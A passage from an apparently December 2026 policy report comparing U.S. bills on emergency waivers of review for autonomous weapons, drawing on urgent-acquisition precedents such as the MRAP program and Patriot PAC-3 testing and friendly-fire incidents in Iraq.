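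- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit;
- weapons that home in on one target that an operator designated by the time of launch, if they don't have to choose among possible targets;
- cyber capabilities that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal;
- six categories that largely repeat the directive's own exclusions, such as mines and unarmed platforms.

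The first exemption is wider than its counterpart in the directive, which covers only the defense of occupied bases and crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. The bill would also drop its testing requirements for exempt weapons, which the directive still requires to be tested. The department's own testing rules would continue, but only as policy.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may leave a bigger gap, which a service in a hurry might find more useful than any waiver. The Senate bill would not count a weapon as autonomous "solely because" it homes in on a "target class" that an operator designated before launch. Under the directive, an operator who names only a model of tank has not selected a target. Under the bill, a missile that picked out any tank of that model in its final approach might need no statutory review. The word "solely" should keep the review in place for a drone that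 also searches a wide area by itself, but the line between final approach and searching is unclear.

### The House bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would leave the review in the directive. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to update the directive to address human responsibility, the ability to intervene, testing, training and records that investigators can audit. The update would also have to cover AI that materially influences decisions about force. Representative Sara Jacobs proposed the provision, as well as the duty to notify Congress of waivers. Another of her sections would set up a program for reporting AI incidents.

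The waiver is not among the subjects Just Security lists. As long as the review remains department policy, the deputy secretary can still waive it unless the Pentagon gives up that power. The 30-day notice to Congress would still apply.

The one real advantage of the House approach is that the Pentagon could correct a bad rule without waiting for Congress. Its weakness is that it would add a list of subjects to an update Trump had already ordered, and let the Pentagon decide how strict to be on each. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen requirements for human control.

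### Exceptions in the separate bills

Five Senate bills deal with autonomous weapons, and they differ most in how they treat emergencies. Coons and Reed introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act is Kelly and Subramanyam's. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which consists almost entirely of three prohibitions. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO), and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wrote the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

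| Text | Who may make an exception | On what finding | For how long | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | The deputy secretary | Urgent military need | No limit | Within 30 days after the waiver |
| Senate defense bill | Nobody named | None, but a sentence protects rapid deployment in a crisis, conflict or war | No limit | None for an exception |
| House defense bill | The deputy secretary, if the updated directive keeps the waiver | Left to the directive | Left to the directive | Within 30 days after a waiver |
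| Coons and Reed | The Secretary | The weapon is "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, and people supervise it continuously | Unclear | Before use, and Congress must not object |
| Slotkin | The Secretary, who may not delegate the decision | Extraordinary circumstances, and an error rate no higher than a human operator's | Unclear | Five-day notice, unclassified, with a possible secret annex |
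| Kelly and Subramanyam | No waiver reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Schiff | Nobody | None; fixed categories are exempt | Permanent for those categories | Twice-yearly reports on fielded weapons that break the rules |
| Gillibrand | Nobody may skip the approval; the Secretary may delay the notice | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security | Does not apply | Within 48 hours after deployment, instead of 15 days before |

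The rules that the exceptions would lift vary between bills. Slotkin's waiver would lift a ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, which is far more serious than skipping a review. The exception in Coons and Reed's bill would exempt a weapon from review and legal requirements. Just Security's comparison lists no exceptions for Kelly's bill, but it also omits Schiff's exempt categories, so Kelly's bill may have some.

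### Arguments over the exceptions

Senator Slotkin wants people to keep making some decisions however good the software becomes. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) calls some command decisions "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide." Her waiver fits that view because the Secretary must sign it personally and can't claim an acceptable error rate without test results. The need for test results also makes the waiver hard to use in an emergency, when a new weapon is least likely to have been tested enough.

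Comparing weapons with human operators could also let risky weapons through if the operators make many errors or if nobody defines their error rate well, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Test conditions matter just as much. In early trials of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, as Just Security recounts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 percent. Maven is not a weapon, but these figures show that a test in good weather could mislead a Secretary about how a weapon would perform in a winter campaign.

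Coons and Reed's exception addresses a different worry, that a review could delay a weapon that would harm fewer bystanders than the one troops already have. That is a good reason to hurry, but the Secretary would need much the same evidence to find a weapon "safer and more reliable" as the reviewers would need to approve it. The exception also requires continuous supervision, which would rule out drones that have to work under jamming. Its condition that Congress must not object could be challenged in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, so the result would depend largely on the form the objection takes. The Senate committee based its text on this bill but left out the exception.

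Schiff's bill keeps the directive's three reviewers for each approval and gives nobody the power to waive their review. This has the advantage that Congress, rather than an official under pressure, would settle the exemptions in advance. Weapons that defend against incoming missiles would be exempt if there were no time for a person to authorize each shot and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. Supervised defensive weapons would lose their exemption from the review if they covered a densely populated area. Exempt weapons would still have to pass the bill's tests, unlike exempt weapons under the Senate's defense bill.

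The objection is that nobody can foresee every emergency. Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact with its operator from attacking any target that an operator had not already selected. If an enemy jammed every radio link over a battlefield, the loitering munition from the example could not hunt launchers there, and only Congress could change that. One exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake, since it covers "unmanned aircraft systems" where the context suggests that Schiff meant defenses against them.

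The HALO Act would leave some room to keep noncompliant weapons in use. Its twice-yearly reports would have to give any justification for keeping such a weapon in the field, which suggests that Schiff expects there to be some. The Secretary would have to stop using any weapon that was already in use when the act took effect and that failed an initial review, but the plan for fixing it may include a justification for "continued use", a phrase the Pentagon would surely rely on.

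Gillibrand's design is the easiest to defend. Even in an emergency, an official ranked no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman would have to determine in writing that testing and legal review were complete. Only the notice to Congress could wait, for up to 48 hours after deployment. Her bill would require that notice only once for each category of AI application, so the military might deploy a second attack drone in the same category without notifying Congress. A commander could also object that the tests usually cause the delay, and her bill never waives them.

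Some campaigners accept waivers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. The rule would exclude time-critical defense, and operational commanders could waive it. That puts the waiver much lower in the chain of command than the directive does, with the people who feel the urgency most. Five seconds is also very little time to check a target, though the group has said separately that operators need enough time and information for genuine judgment.

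The Pentagon's public position implies that existing rules are enough. The official who gave NOTUS a statement in June did not discuss the bills, but said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. That is true under any of these texts, but it leaves open who should check the software before an operator has to rely on it.

Republicans are harder to sort into supporters and opponents. Senator Mike Rounds, who worries that rules on AI go out of date within months, told NOTUS that lawmakers also have to consider what adversaries are about to bring to battle. His worry about outdated rules is a fair argument against writing technical details into law, and Congress could address it by specifying only who must approve a weapon and leaving the checklist to the department. Other Republicans want a statute. In July, Representative Tom Barrett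 of Michigan, who called for safeguards to be in place "now", joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in a House bill on human oversight. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the bill as putting current Pentagon policy into law.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had enacted the defense act or any of the separate bills. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee followed on June 10 by 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Although Kelly had succeeded in shaping section 1647, he voted against the bill because he objected to its cost and to Trump going to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

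Both chambers must pass their versions, then agree on and pass a common text before it goes to the president. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put safeguards into the act. The lateness alone means little, since negotiators did not release the previous year's text until December. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which gives the negotiators some common ground. But they have to choose between a statute and an order to update the directive. If they take the House text or drop both, the deputy secretary keeps the urgent-need waiver for as long as the Pentagon wants it.

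## Urgent buying rules and the armored vehicles for Iraq

Congress has yet to decide whether the review of autonomous weapons should have an emergency exception in law. It has already written several such exceptions for military equipment in general. Most of them define the emergency, and some limit the money or the time. The Pentagon's rush to get mine-resistant trucks to Iraq from 2007 is also a well-documented case of fast buying in wartime.

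### Urgent operational needs

The Joint Staff validates a commander's urgent operational need if it is a joint request, and otherwise the service does. A validated request opens the fast track in the Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), also known as Instruction 5000.81, which is for equipment that can reach troops in under two years. The equipment should need little development, use proven technology and suit a fixed-price contract, although the official who decides on the program can make exceptions to all of these conditions. It may not cost more than $525 million to develop and test, or $3.065 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars. The instruction was still in use in December 2025, when the U.S. Air Force's *DoDI 5000.81_DAFI63-147* (2025) added the service's own rules to it.

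Program managers save time mainly by cutting paperwork and doing several steps at once. A short test plan usually replaces the normal master plan. Engineers must still assess the equipment's performance and safety, but they don't have to fix every fault, even one that affects safety, before troops receive the equipment. The deciding official consults the users and chooses which risks to accept. The troops then get a list of known hazards and work out tactics to reduce them.

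Under the urgent buying rules, if the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees a program, it must agree that the equipment has had an adequate review and performs satisfactorily. This gives the Pentagon's testers more power than they have under the urgent-need waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant without hearing from them.

The fast track also requires an assessment of how the equipment performs after deployment and a decision about its future. Within a year of deployment, the service must appoint an official to recommend whether to scrap the equipment, keep it for the current conflict, or turn it into a regular program with its own budget. The head of the service must decide within four months of the recommendation. If the service keeps the equipment only for the conflict, it must make that decision again at least every two years. The schedule has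 a gap, because the official has no deadline for finishing the analysis.

The loitering munition from the earlier example is a poor fit for this track. Software that recognizes a rocket launcher and attacks it without further input is hardly proven technology, so the Army would need an exception. If DOT&E oversaw the program, the Army would have to submit its test plan 60 days before testing began, which would take up the commander's whole schedule unless someone waived that rule. The fault found on day 50, when the munition mistook fuel trucks for launchers, would not automatically stop deployment. The munition would still need the senior review, because an urgent operational need changes how the Army buys a weapon but doesn't exempt the weapon from the directive.

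### Rapid acquisition authority

If ordinary laws block an urgent purchase, the Secretary or the deputy secretary can invoke rapid acquisition authority, which began in section 806 of the defense act for fiscal year 2003. Two years later Congress tied it to combat deaths. The House committee called it a "quick start" bridge to the normal process, and programs had to move to that process within two years, according to Wifcon. Congress has since loosened the conditions. The fiscal year 2011 act replaced "fatalities" with "casualties", according to Wifcon, so injuries were enough. Wifcon's *Expansion of rapid acquisition authority* shows that by the fiscal year 2016 version, casualties only had to be likely.

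The current law is in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*. As amended in December 2024, it covers three kinds of emergency:

- a documented deficiency that has caused combat casualties or is likely to;
- a documented deficiency in a current or expected contingency operation that could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission;
- a gap in cyber defenses or weapons that has led, or is likely to lead, to deaths, mission failure, destruction or economic harm.

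The Secretary or the deputy must put the finding in writing and name a senior official to get the equipment to troops, with the goal of signing a contract within 15 days. That official may waive laws and regulations on requirements, testing, production, fielding and contracting, but not civil or criminal penalties or the laws on spending public money. The Pentagon can buy no more than $200 million of equipment a year this way for each kind of emergency.

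Congress also limited how much weight the tests can carry in the decision to deploy. DOT&E sets the procedures for an operational assessment, and whoever decides on deployment must receive information about any faults found. But the Pentagon's rules may not make any such fault the determining factor. If troops get the equipment before operational testing ends, DOT&E can use records from the field to finish its evaluation. If equipment from a program it oversees goes into combat that early, DOT&E must also report to Congress.

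The defense committees hear about these purchases sooner than they would about an autonomous weapon under section 130g, which allows 30 days. For casualties and cyber needs, the Secretary must notify them within 15 days after the finding. For contingency operations, the Secretary must notify them at least 10 days before the finding takes effect. The notice must list the equipment, the cost and the source of the money, but it need not list the laws that the official waived.

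Rapid acquisition authority normally deals with buying and testing and does not affect the senior review, but its wording may be broad enough to cover the review. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.81 describes the authority as a way to waive "a law, policy, directive, or regulation". Since the senior review is required by a directive on development and fielding, the designated official could argue that the authority allows a waiver of it. Section 130g would then arguably not apply, as with a waiver by the Barrier Removal Board.

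The same argument could weaken a review written into law. If Congress enacts section 1647 of the Senate's defense bill, its verification requirement will be a provision of law about fielding. A Pentagon lawyer could then claim that rapid acquisition authority lets an official waive the requirement for a purchase within the spending cap. Committee lawyers could reply that a newer and more specific statute should prevail, but the negotiators could settle the matter by adding one sentence excluding the review from that authority.

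### The 2016 waiver of acquisition law

Section 806 of the defense act for fiscal year 2016 gave the Secretary a separate power to waive acquisition law for "vital" capabilities that the armed forces could not otherwise get. The section, printed in Wifcon's *Secretary of Defense waiver of acquisition laws*, covers the same four subjects as rapid acquisition authority, from setting requirements to awarding contracts, but it does not require casualties or a war and has no spending cap. The Secretary must make the decision personally and name a senior official who is "personally responsible and accountable" for delivering the equipment.

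The Secretary must also make three findings. The first is that the purchase is in the vital national security interest of the United States, and the second is that the law in question impedes the purchase in a way that would undermine national security. The third, which is the most useful model for the senior review, is that the law's underlying purpose "can be addressed in a different manner or at a different time". An official who waived a test under this section would therefore need another way to learn what the test would have shown, or a plan to run it later. The deputy secretary can waive the review of an autonomous weapon without making any such finding.

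The Secretary originally had to notify the defense committees at least 30 days before using the waiver. The notice had to identify each law to be waived, explain how it got in the way, and describe how and when the Secretary would serve its purpose instead. In late 2016 Congress replaced that rule with the one in Wifcon's *Modified notification requirement for exercise of waiver authority*. The Secretary now has until 10 days after using the waiver to notify the committees, and need only give its details and expected benefits.

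It is hard to see why Congress dropped the list of explanations along with the advance notice. The Secretary still has to find that the waived law's purpose can be met another way, but no longer has to tell Congress how.

### Contracts without full competition

Federal agencies normally have to let all qualified companies compete for a contract. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows seven exceptions, one of them for "unusual and compelling urgency". This exception applies when delay would cause the government serious financial or other injury, and an agency can't use it to make up for poor planning. Officials generally must justify such a contract in writing, though they may do so after signing it, and generally must publish the justification within 30 days. The contract may last no longer than a year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances. The exception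 and the general duty to justify these contracts in writing were still in force in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

At Congress's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited how the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development used the exception in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2014) reports that the Pentagon spent $12.5 billion on urgent contracts, about 3 percent of its spending on contracts awarded without competition. The auditors examined 62 contracts from the three agencies, but the sample was not representative, so the results do not give rates for all urgent contracts.

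Agencies had wrongly recorded 28 of the 62 as urgent. Most of the 28 were small purchases made under simpler rules, including drapes and holiday gifts. Of the 34 that did use the exception, 10 ran for more than a year, and the agencies had not obtained the required finding for any of them. Eight of the 10 started within the limit and passed it when officials extended them. Some officials told GAO that each extension was a separate action that restarted the one-year limit. Eleven of the 34 justifications were vague about the harm a delay would cause.

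One Army purchase shows how officials can stay within each limit and still avoid the oversight. The Army wanted 513 armored vehicles for Afghan forces. It bought 73 under the urgency exception for $85.1 million, $0.4 million below the level that required the senior procurement executive's approval. Three months later it added the other 440 under a different exception, for more than $576 million and up to three more years. The executive approved the addition, but nobody asked the head of the agency for a finding on the one-year limit. DoD, GSA and NASA, the three agencies that issue the contracting rules, later moved to revise them in response to the audit.

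Many of the Pentagon's urgent purchases for combat reached troops within 3 to 20 months, and the Army fielded 29 surveillance balloons in 10 months by using an existing design. The failures came when the technology was new. The Air Force's research laboratory twice judged the Blue Devil airship unsuitable for rapid fielding. The Secretary of Defense had declared it an urgent need between those two assessments, and the Air Force signed the contract anyway. It spent more than $149 million on the airship, then canceled it in June 2012 without deploying it. The cost of Orion, a drone meant to fill another urgent need, tripled to about $15 million, and the drone was still in development almost three years after officials had validated the need.

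| | Urgent-need waiver | Rapid acquisition authority | 2016 acquisition waiver | Urgency contracting exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | "Urgent military need", undefined | Casualties, a threat to life or a critical mission, or a serious cyber gap | Vital national security interest | Delay would seriously injure the government |
| Who decides | The deputy secretary | The Secretary or deputy makes the finding; a named official waives the rules | The Secretary alone | Contracting officials, of higher rank for larger sums |
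| Limit | None | $200 million a year for each kind of emergency | None on money or time | One year, unless the agency head extends it |
| Notice | To Congress, within 30 days after | To Congress, within 15 days after or at least 10 days before | To Congress, within 10 days after | Public, generally within 30 days after award |

### Testing the MRAP while building it

Homemade bombs caused about three-quarters of US casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Humvee, the military's standard light vehicle, has a flat underside that takes the full force of a blast. MRAP (Mine Resistant Ambush Protected) vehicles are heavy armored trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast. Marine commanders asked for 1,169 better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps responded with extra-armored Humvees and signed its first MRAP contract 21 months after the request, according to *Defense Acquisitions*,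 Sullivan's (2009) testimony to Congress for GAO.

After that the program moved fast. In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense made it the Pentagon's top-priority purchase, which gave its makers first claim on steel and other scarce materials. The Marine Corps had signed contracts with nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for initial tests. It dropped one company that could not deliver in time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. It placed larger orders with the rest as results came in.

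| Date | Buying and fielding | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Commanders file the urgent request | |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps orders the first 144 vehicles from one company | |
| March 2007 | Production is under way | Blast and road tests begin |
| October 2007 | The first units are ready to operate the vehicles | Operational tests begin |
| March 2008 | Companies have built 6,935 vehicles | Operational tests continue |
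| June 2008 | More than 9,000 vehicles have been delivered | Operational tests end |
| July 2009 | Companies have built 16,204 vehicles, and 13,848 are in the two war zones | |

The Pentagon kept the required tests but changed their order. A Navy official told the program to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). Early trials focused on whether the crew would survive a blast. Longer road tests, tests with stronger bombs and trials with ordinary troops came later, and the Marine Corps had ordered thousands of vehicles by the time those trials began.

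The armored vehicles had cost about $22.7 billion to buy by 2009, or roughly $1.4 million each. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* put the later total at $45 billion for 27,000 vehicles.

### Faults found after fielding

In operational tests, all six models protected their crews against the threats in the requirements, according to DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*. But the office rated two "not operationally suitable", mainly because they broke down too often. One was also hard to tow. All six were awkward off the road and in narrow streets because of their size and weight. DOT&E accepted that the war had made the hurry necessary, but pointed out that the hurry left little chance to change the designs before troops depended on them.

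Sullivan told Congress that the Army Evaluation Center rated all six models suitable "with limitations". DOT&E, which does not answer to the Army, failed two of them on suitability. The two offices may have applied different standards, but their disagreement is still a reason to care who evaluates a rushed weapon, because a service that receives an urgent-need waiver mostly evaluates its own weapons.

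A lighter model called the Dash did worse. The program bought 822 in September 2008 for better mobility. Tests that ended in December 2009 found that the Dash could not cross open country and was not effective for the war in Afghanistan, according to DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles*. It averaged 121 miles between serious failures, against a requirement of 600. Engineers fitted a new suspension, and DOT&E rated the improved Dash effective and suitable after tests in June 2011, almost three years after the purchase. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying a separate all-terrain MRAP for Afghanistan. GAO put the cost at $12.5 billion.

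DOT&E reported that, after the wars, the services planned to keep only 12,092 of the 27,701 trucks that companies had built. The Pentagon bought the trucks for a particular danger, so giving up the rest was not necessarily wasteful. But it shows why someone should have to decide later whether to keep emergency equipment permanently.

### Did the vehicles save lives?

Officials credited the MRAP with saving many lives. Ashton Carter, who issued the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, told USA Today that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, Breaking Defense (2012) reported. Diplomatic Courier gave casualty rates after a bomb explosion, counting deaths and injuries, of 6 percent for MRAPs, 15 percent for the M1 tank and 22 percent for armored Humvees.

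In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) instead studied whole battalions, using restricted military data on about a fifth of the Army battalions in one war zone over 71 months. They concealed which war it was in the public paper, but had named Iraq in slides the year before, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2010). For each battalion and month, they compared the number of deaths with the estimated number of light, medium and heavy vehicles. Their statistical model adjusted for lasting differences between units and for monthly changes in the fighting in each province.

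Medium vehicles were worth buying for the infantry. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones reduced deaths at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. The economists' preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, a common figure for the value of a life in cost-benefit studies. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones, the group that includes the MRAP, did not appreciably reduce deaths further, though a heavy vehicle cost about $600,000 and a medium one $170,000. In tank and cavalry battalions, better-armored trucks seemed to increase deaths, because the units used them in place of tanks and other tracked vehicles.

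Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reported that the MRAP program office disputed the data. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, also objected in Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) that the economists had used a narrow set of data to judge a program that served all four services in two wars. He later argued that researchers should review casualty reports attack by attack.

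Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agreed that soldiers are safer in an MRAP when a bomb explodes, but objected that people change their behavior. Insurgents facing better trucks may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safer may take more risks. Some crews avoided dirt roads and bridges that could not carry the weight. A count of a battalion's total deaths includes these effects, which a comparison of explosions misses. They also noted that Army casualties in Iraq had started to fall before large numbers of MRAPs arrived. They conceded one of Gayl's points, that the Army's totals had left out some early vehicles, but thought there were too few to change the result.

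Both findings can be true, since the armor protected passengers very well and an enemy who adapted could have cancelled part of the gain. But the battalion study is limited evidence against the MRAP. The heavy trucks arrived in a relatively quiet period, when there were fewer deaths to prevent, and the economists found tentative signs that the trucks would have been worth their cost in heavier fighting. They also had to estimate how many vehicles each unit had, and they left out benefits such as more successful missions. It is reasonable to believe that MRAPs saved lives, but the figure of 14 cannot be used to calculate how many.

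If MRAPs would have done the most good during the worst fighting, the most harmful delay was the 21 months before the first contract. That delay happened because the Marine Corps had chosen a different vehicle, not because of testing, so waiving every test would not have shortened it.

### From trucks to autonomous weapons

The MRAP is the best precedent for someone who wants to field an autonomous weapon before testing ends. Troops were dying, the existing vehicle was worse, and GAO judged the hurried program a success. The Army could copy the program's method by ordering a few of the loitering munitions, testing for the most dangerous failures first, and issuing more only as the results improved.

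That method depended on conditions a new autonomous weapon may not meet. Sullivan credited the program's success partly to proven technology and minimal requirements. The most important question about an MRAP was whether its crew would survive a blast, and engineers could learn a lot about that by testing a few trucks with explosives. To learn whether a munition can tell a launcher from a fuel truck, they need to test it in many kinds of light, weather and terrain, and against decoys. If the recognition software is new, Blue Devil and Orion are closer comparisons than the MRAP.

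The people at risk are also different. Instruction 5000.81 has the deciding official consult the users about which faults to accept. This is fair for a truck, since the users ride in it, but a munition's error might kill the driver of a fuel truck, who is not consulted. The fault may also go unnoticed. A crew knows when its truck has broken down, but a unit that fires at a target many miles away may record a burning fuel truck as a destroyed launcher. When field tests are impractical, the instruction allows an assessment based on user feedback, which could be badly wrong for such a weapon.

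Faulty software is easier to replace than a suspension, which favors fielding early and correcting later. But every copy of the munition would have the same fault, and engineers would also have to test the correction.

Spending caps would also restrain drones much less than trucks. At the MRAP's average cost, $200 million would buy about 140 vehicles, but it would buy more than 2,000 drones that cost less than $100,000 each. For cheap weapons, a limit on their number or on where they can be used would be more restrictive than a spending cap.

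The economists' point about behavior applies more strongly to a weapon that chooses targets. An enemy who learned what the munition looks for could hide launchers among civilian trucks or drive them only at dusk. Commanders might send the munition into places where they would not risk a pilot. A high score on a test range would not predict either response, so a weapon rushed into service needs to be assessed in use even if it passed every test.

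The Pentagon could apply the later decision from its urgent buying rules to autonomous weapons almost unchanged. Within a year of a waiver, an official would have to recommend withdrawing the weapon, keeping it for the current conflict, or sending it through the full senior review. The deputy secretary would also say at the start how and when someone would check what the waived review was meant to check, as in the third finding from the 2016 acquisition waiver. GAO's audit suggests that the time limit should run from the first waiver and cover every later version of the weapon. Otherwise, officials could treat each software update as a new weapon and restart the time limit.

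## Missile defenses fielded before testing was finished

The Pentagon rushed two missile defenses into service in the early 2000s. They are closer to autonomous weapons than the MRAP, which carries people and doesn't select targets, because their software does much of the target selection. The Army used its Patriot system in Iraq in 2003 with a new missile that had done badly in tests the year before, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which defends the United States against long-range missiles, entered service in 2004 based on a few simple tests. Neither weapon used the urgent-need waiver, which did not exist until the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012.

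### The testing laws and their exceptions

Two federal laws make testing a condition of mass production. One, section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until its first round of operational tests is complete. Computer modeling alone does not count as a test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, must approve the test plan in writing. Before the Pentagon commits to full production, DOT&E must also report to the congressional defense committees on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The rule was still in force in November 2026, according to an online copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*.

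Section 4172 covers live-fire testing. Engineers load a vehicle or aircraft for combat, including fuel and explosives, and fire at it with the munitions an enemy is likely to use, mainly to learn what would happen to the people inside. They also fire new missiles at realistic targets to learn whether a hit destroys the target. The tests must come early enough for engineers to correct the design.

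| | Operational testing | Live-fire testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lift the requirement | Nobody under section 4171, though other laws allow waivers | The Secretary of Defense, or the president in time of war or mobilization |
| Finding | Does not apply | The Secretary must find the tests unreasonably expensive and impractical; the president need not make a finding |
| Substitute for the tests | Does not apply | The Secretary must tell Congress how the Pentagon will evaluate the weapon instead; the president need not |
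| If troops get the weapon early | DOT&E reports on it as soon as practicable | The Secretary reports on the state of the tests as soon as practicable |

The president's power resembles the urgent-need waiver. Section 4172 of the U.S. Code does not define war or mobilization, set an end date, or require notice. The Secretary's power is much more limited.

An official who wants to skip operational tests needs another law, such as the rapid acquisition authority for urgent purchases. But often nobody needs a waiver, because section 4171 limits only full production. A service can use early units in combat while tests are still going on, or even after they have gone badly. Section 4171 also covers only major programs, so it might never apply to a cheap loitering munition.

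Thomas Christie, who ran the testing office at the time, thought this was happening too often. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* he wrote that the year had seen "weapons deployed without adequate testing due to the pressures of war". Testers could also do little formal testing of the Predator drone that year because the aircraft were being used in the campaign that followed the September 11 attacks.

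A new law required Christie to list every case in which a service had waived or departed from a testing requirement. He named four weapons, including a small Army drone and a missile that defends ships. His report is public, but Congress does not require public reports on waivers of the senior review.

### The PAC-3 missile in 2002

The new Patriot missile, PAC-3 (Patriot Advanced Capability-3), destroys a target by ramming it. The contractor's staff ran the developmental tests, in which the missile missed only one of ten targets. Soldiers then ran four operational tests under more realistic conditions, and something went wrong in each. The Missile Defense Agency's *Patriot PAC-3 Operational Test* (2002) describes the February trial, and SpaceNews published the manufacturer's list of the other three.

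| Date in 2002 | What the PAC-3 missiles did |
|---|---|
| February 16 | One missed a target standing in for a cruise missile |
| March 21 | One destroyed a ballistic missile; its backup did not launch because a generator failed |
| April 25 | One did not fire; another hit its target but did not destroy the warhead |
| May 30 | One destroyed a ballistic missile; its backup did not fire |

*PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* (Boese, 2002) reports that PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five assigned targets. The Missile Defense Agency titled its notice of the last trial *PAC-3 Test Successful* (2002), although the test was designed to fire two missiles in quick succession and only one launched. A Lockheed Martin vice president told FlightGlobal that five of the six missiles fired had worked, and that 80 percent of the issues "had nothing to do with the missiles".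 This is a fair defense of the missile, but a crew under attack also needs the generator and the launch software to work.

Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who led the Missile Defense Agency, said in June that troops should have the PAC-3 as soon as possible. He said its faults were "not severe" and the United States had nothing equivalent. The Army had more than 20 of the missiles in storage by then. It postponed the full-production decision due in September, and DOT&E completed its report on the missile in October. Late in the year the Pentagon nevertheless raised its planned purchases to 208 missiles over two years. As units with the new missile left for the Gulf, FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon had put off the full-production decision until 2004 because of the test problems.

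Officials could do all this without a waiver because the PAC-3 was still in low-rate production. They also knew that the system had performed poorly in tests run by soldiers. Those tests had exposed a failure to fire two missiles in a salvo, which engineers traced to a software fault and corrected. In Iraq, the system then stopped two ballistic missiles with PAC-3s fired in quick succession, according to DOT&E. If the Army had skipped the tests, its crews might have discovered the fault during an Iraqi missile attack.

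### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

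In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* discusses White's death. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the battery mistakenly tracked the plane, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

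*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the war. Its full report is secret, and the public summary does not go through the Navy case step by step. Together the two inquiries describe several separate failures.

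Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles partly by how they fly. Programmers had based its criteria on the many types in use worldwide, so the criteria were so broad that a jet descending toward its base could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

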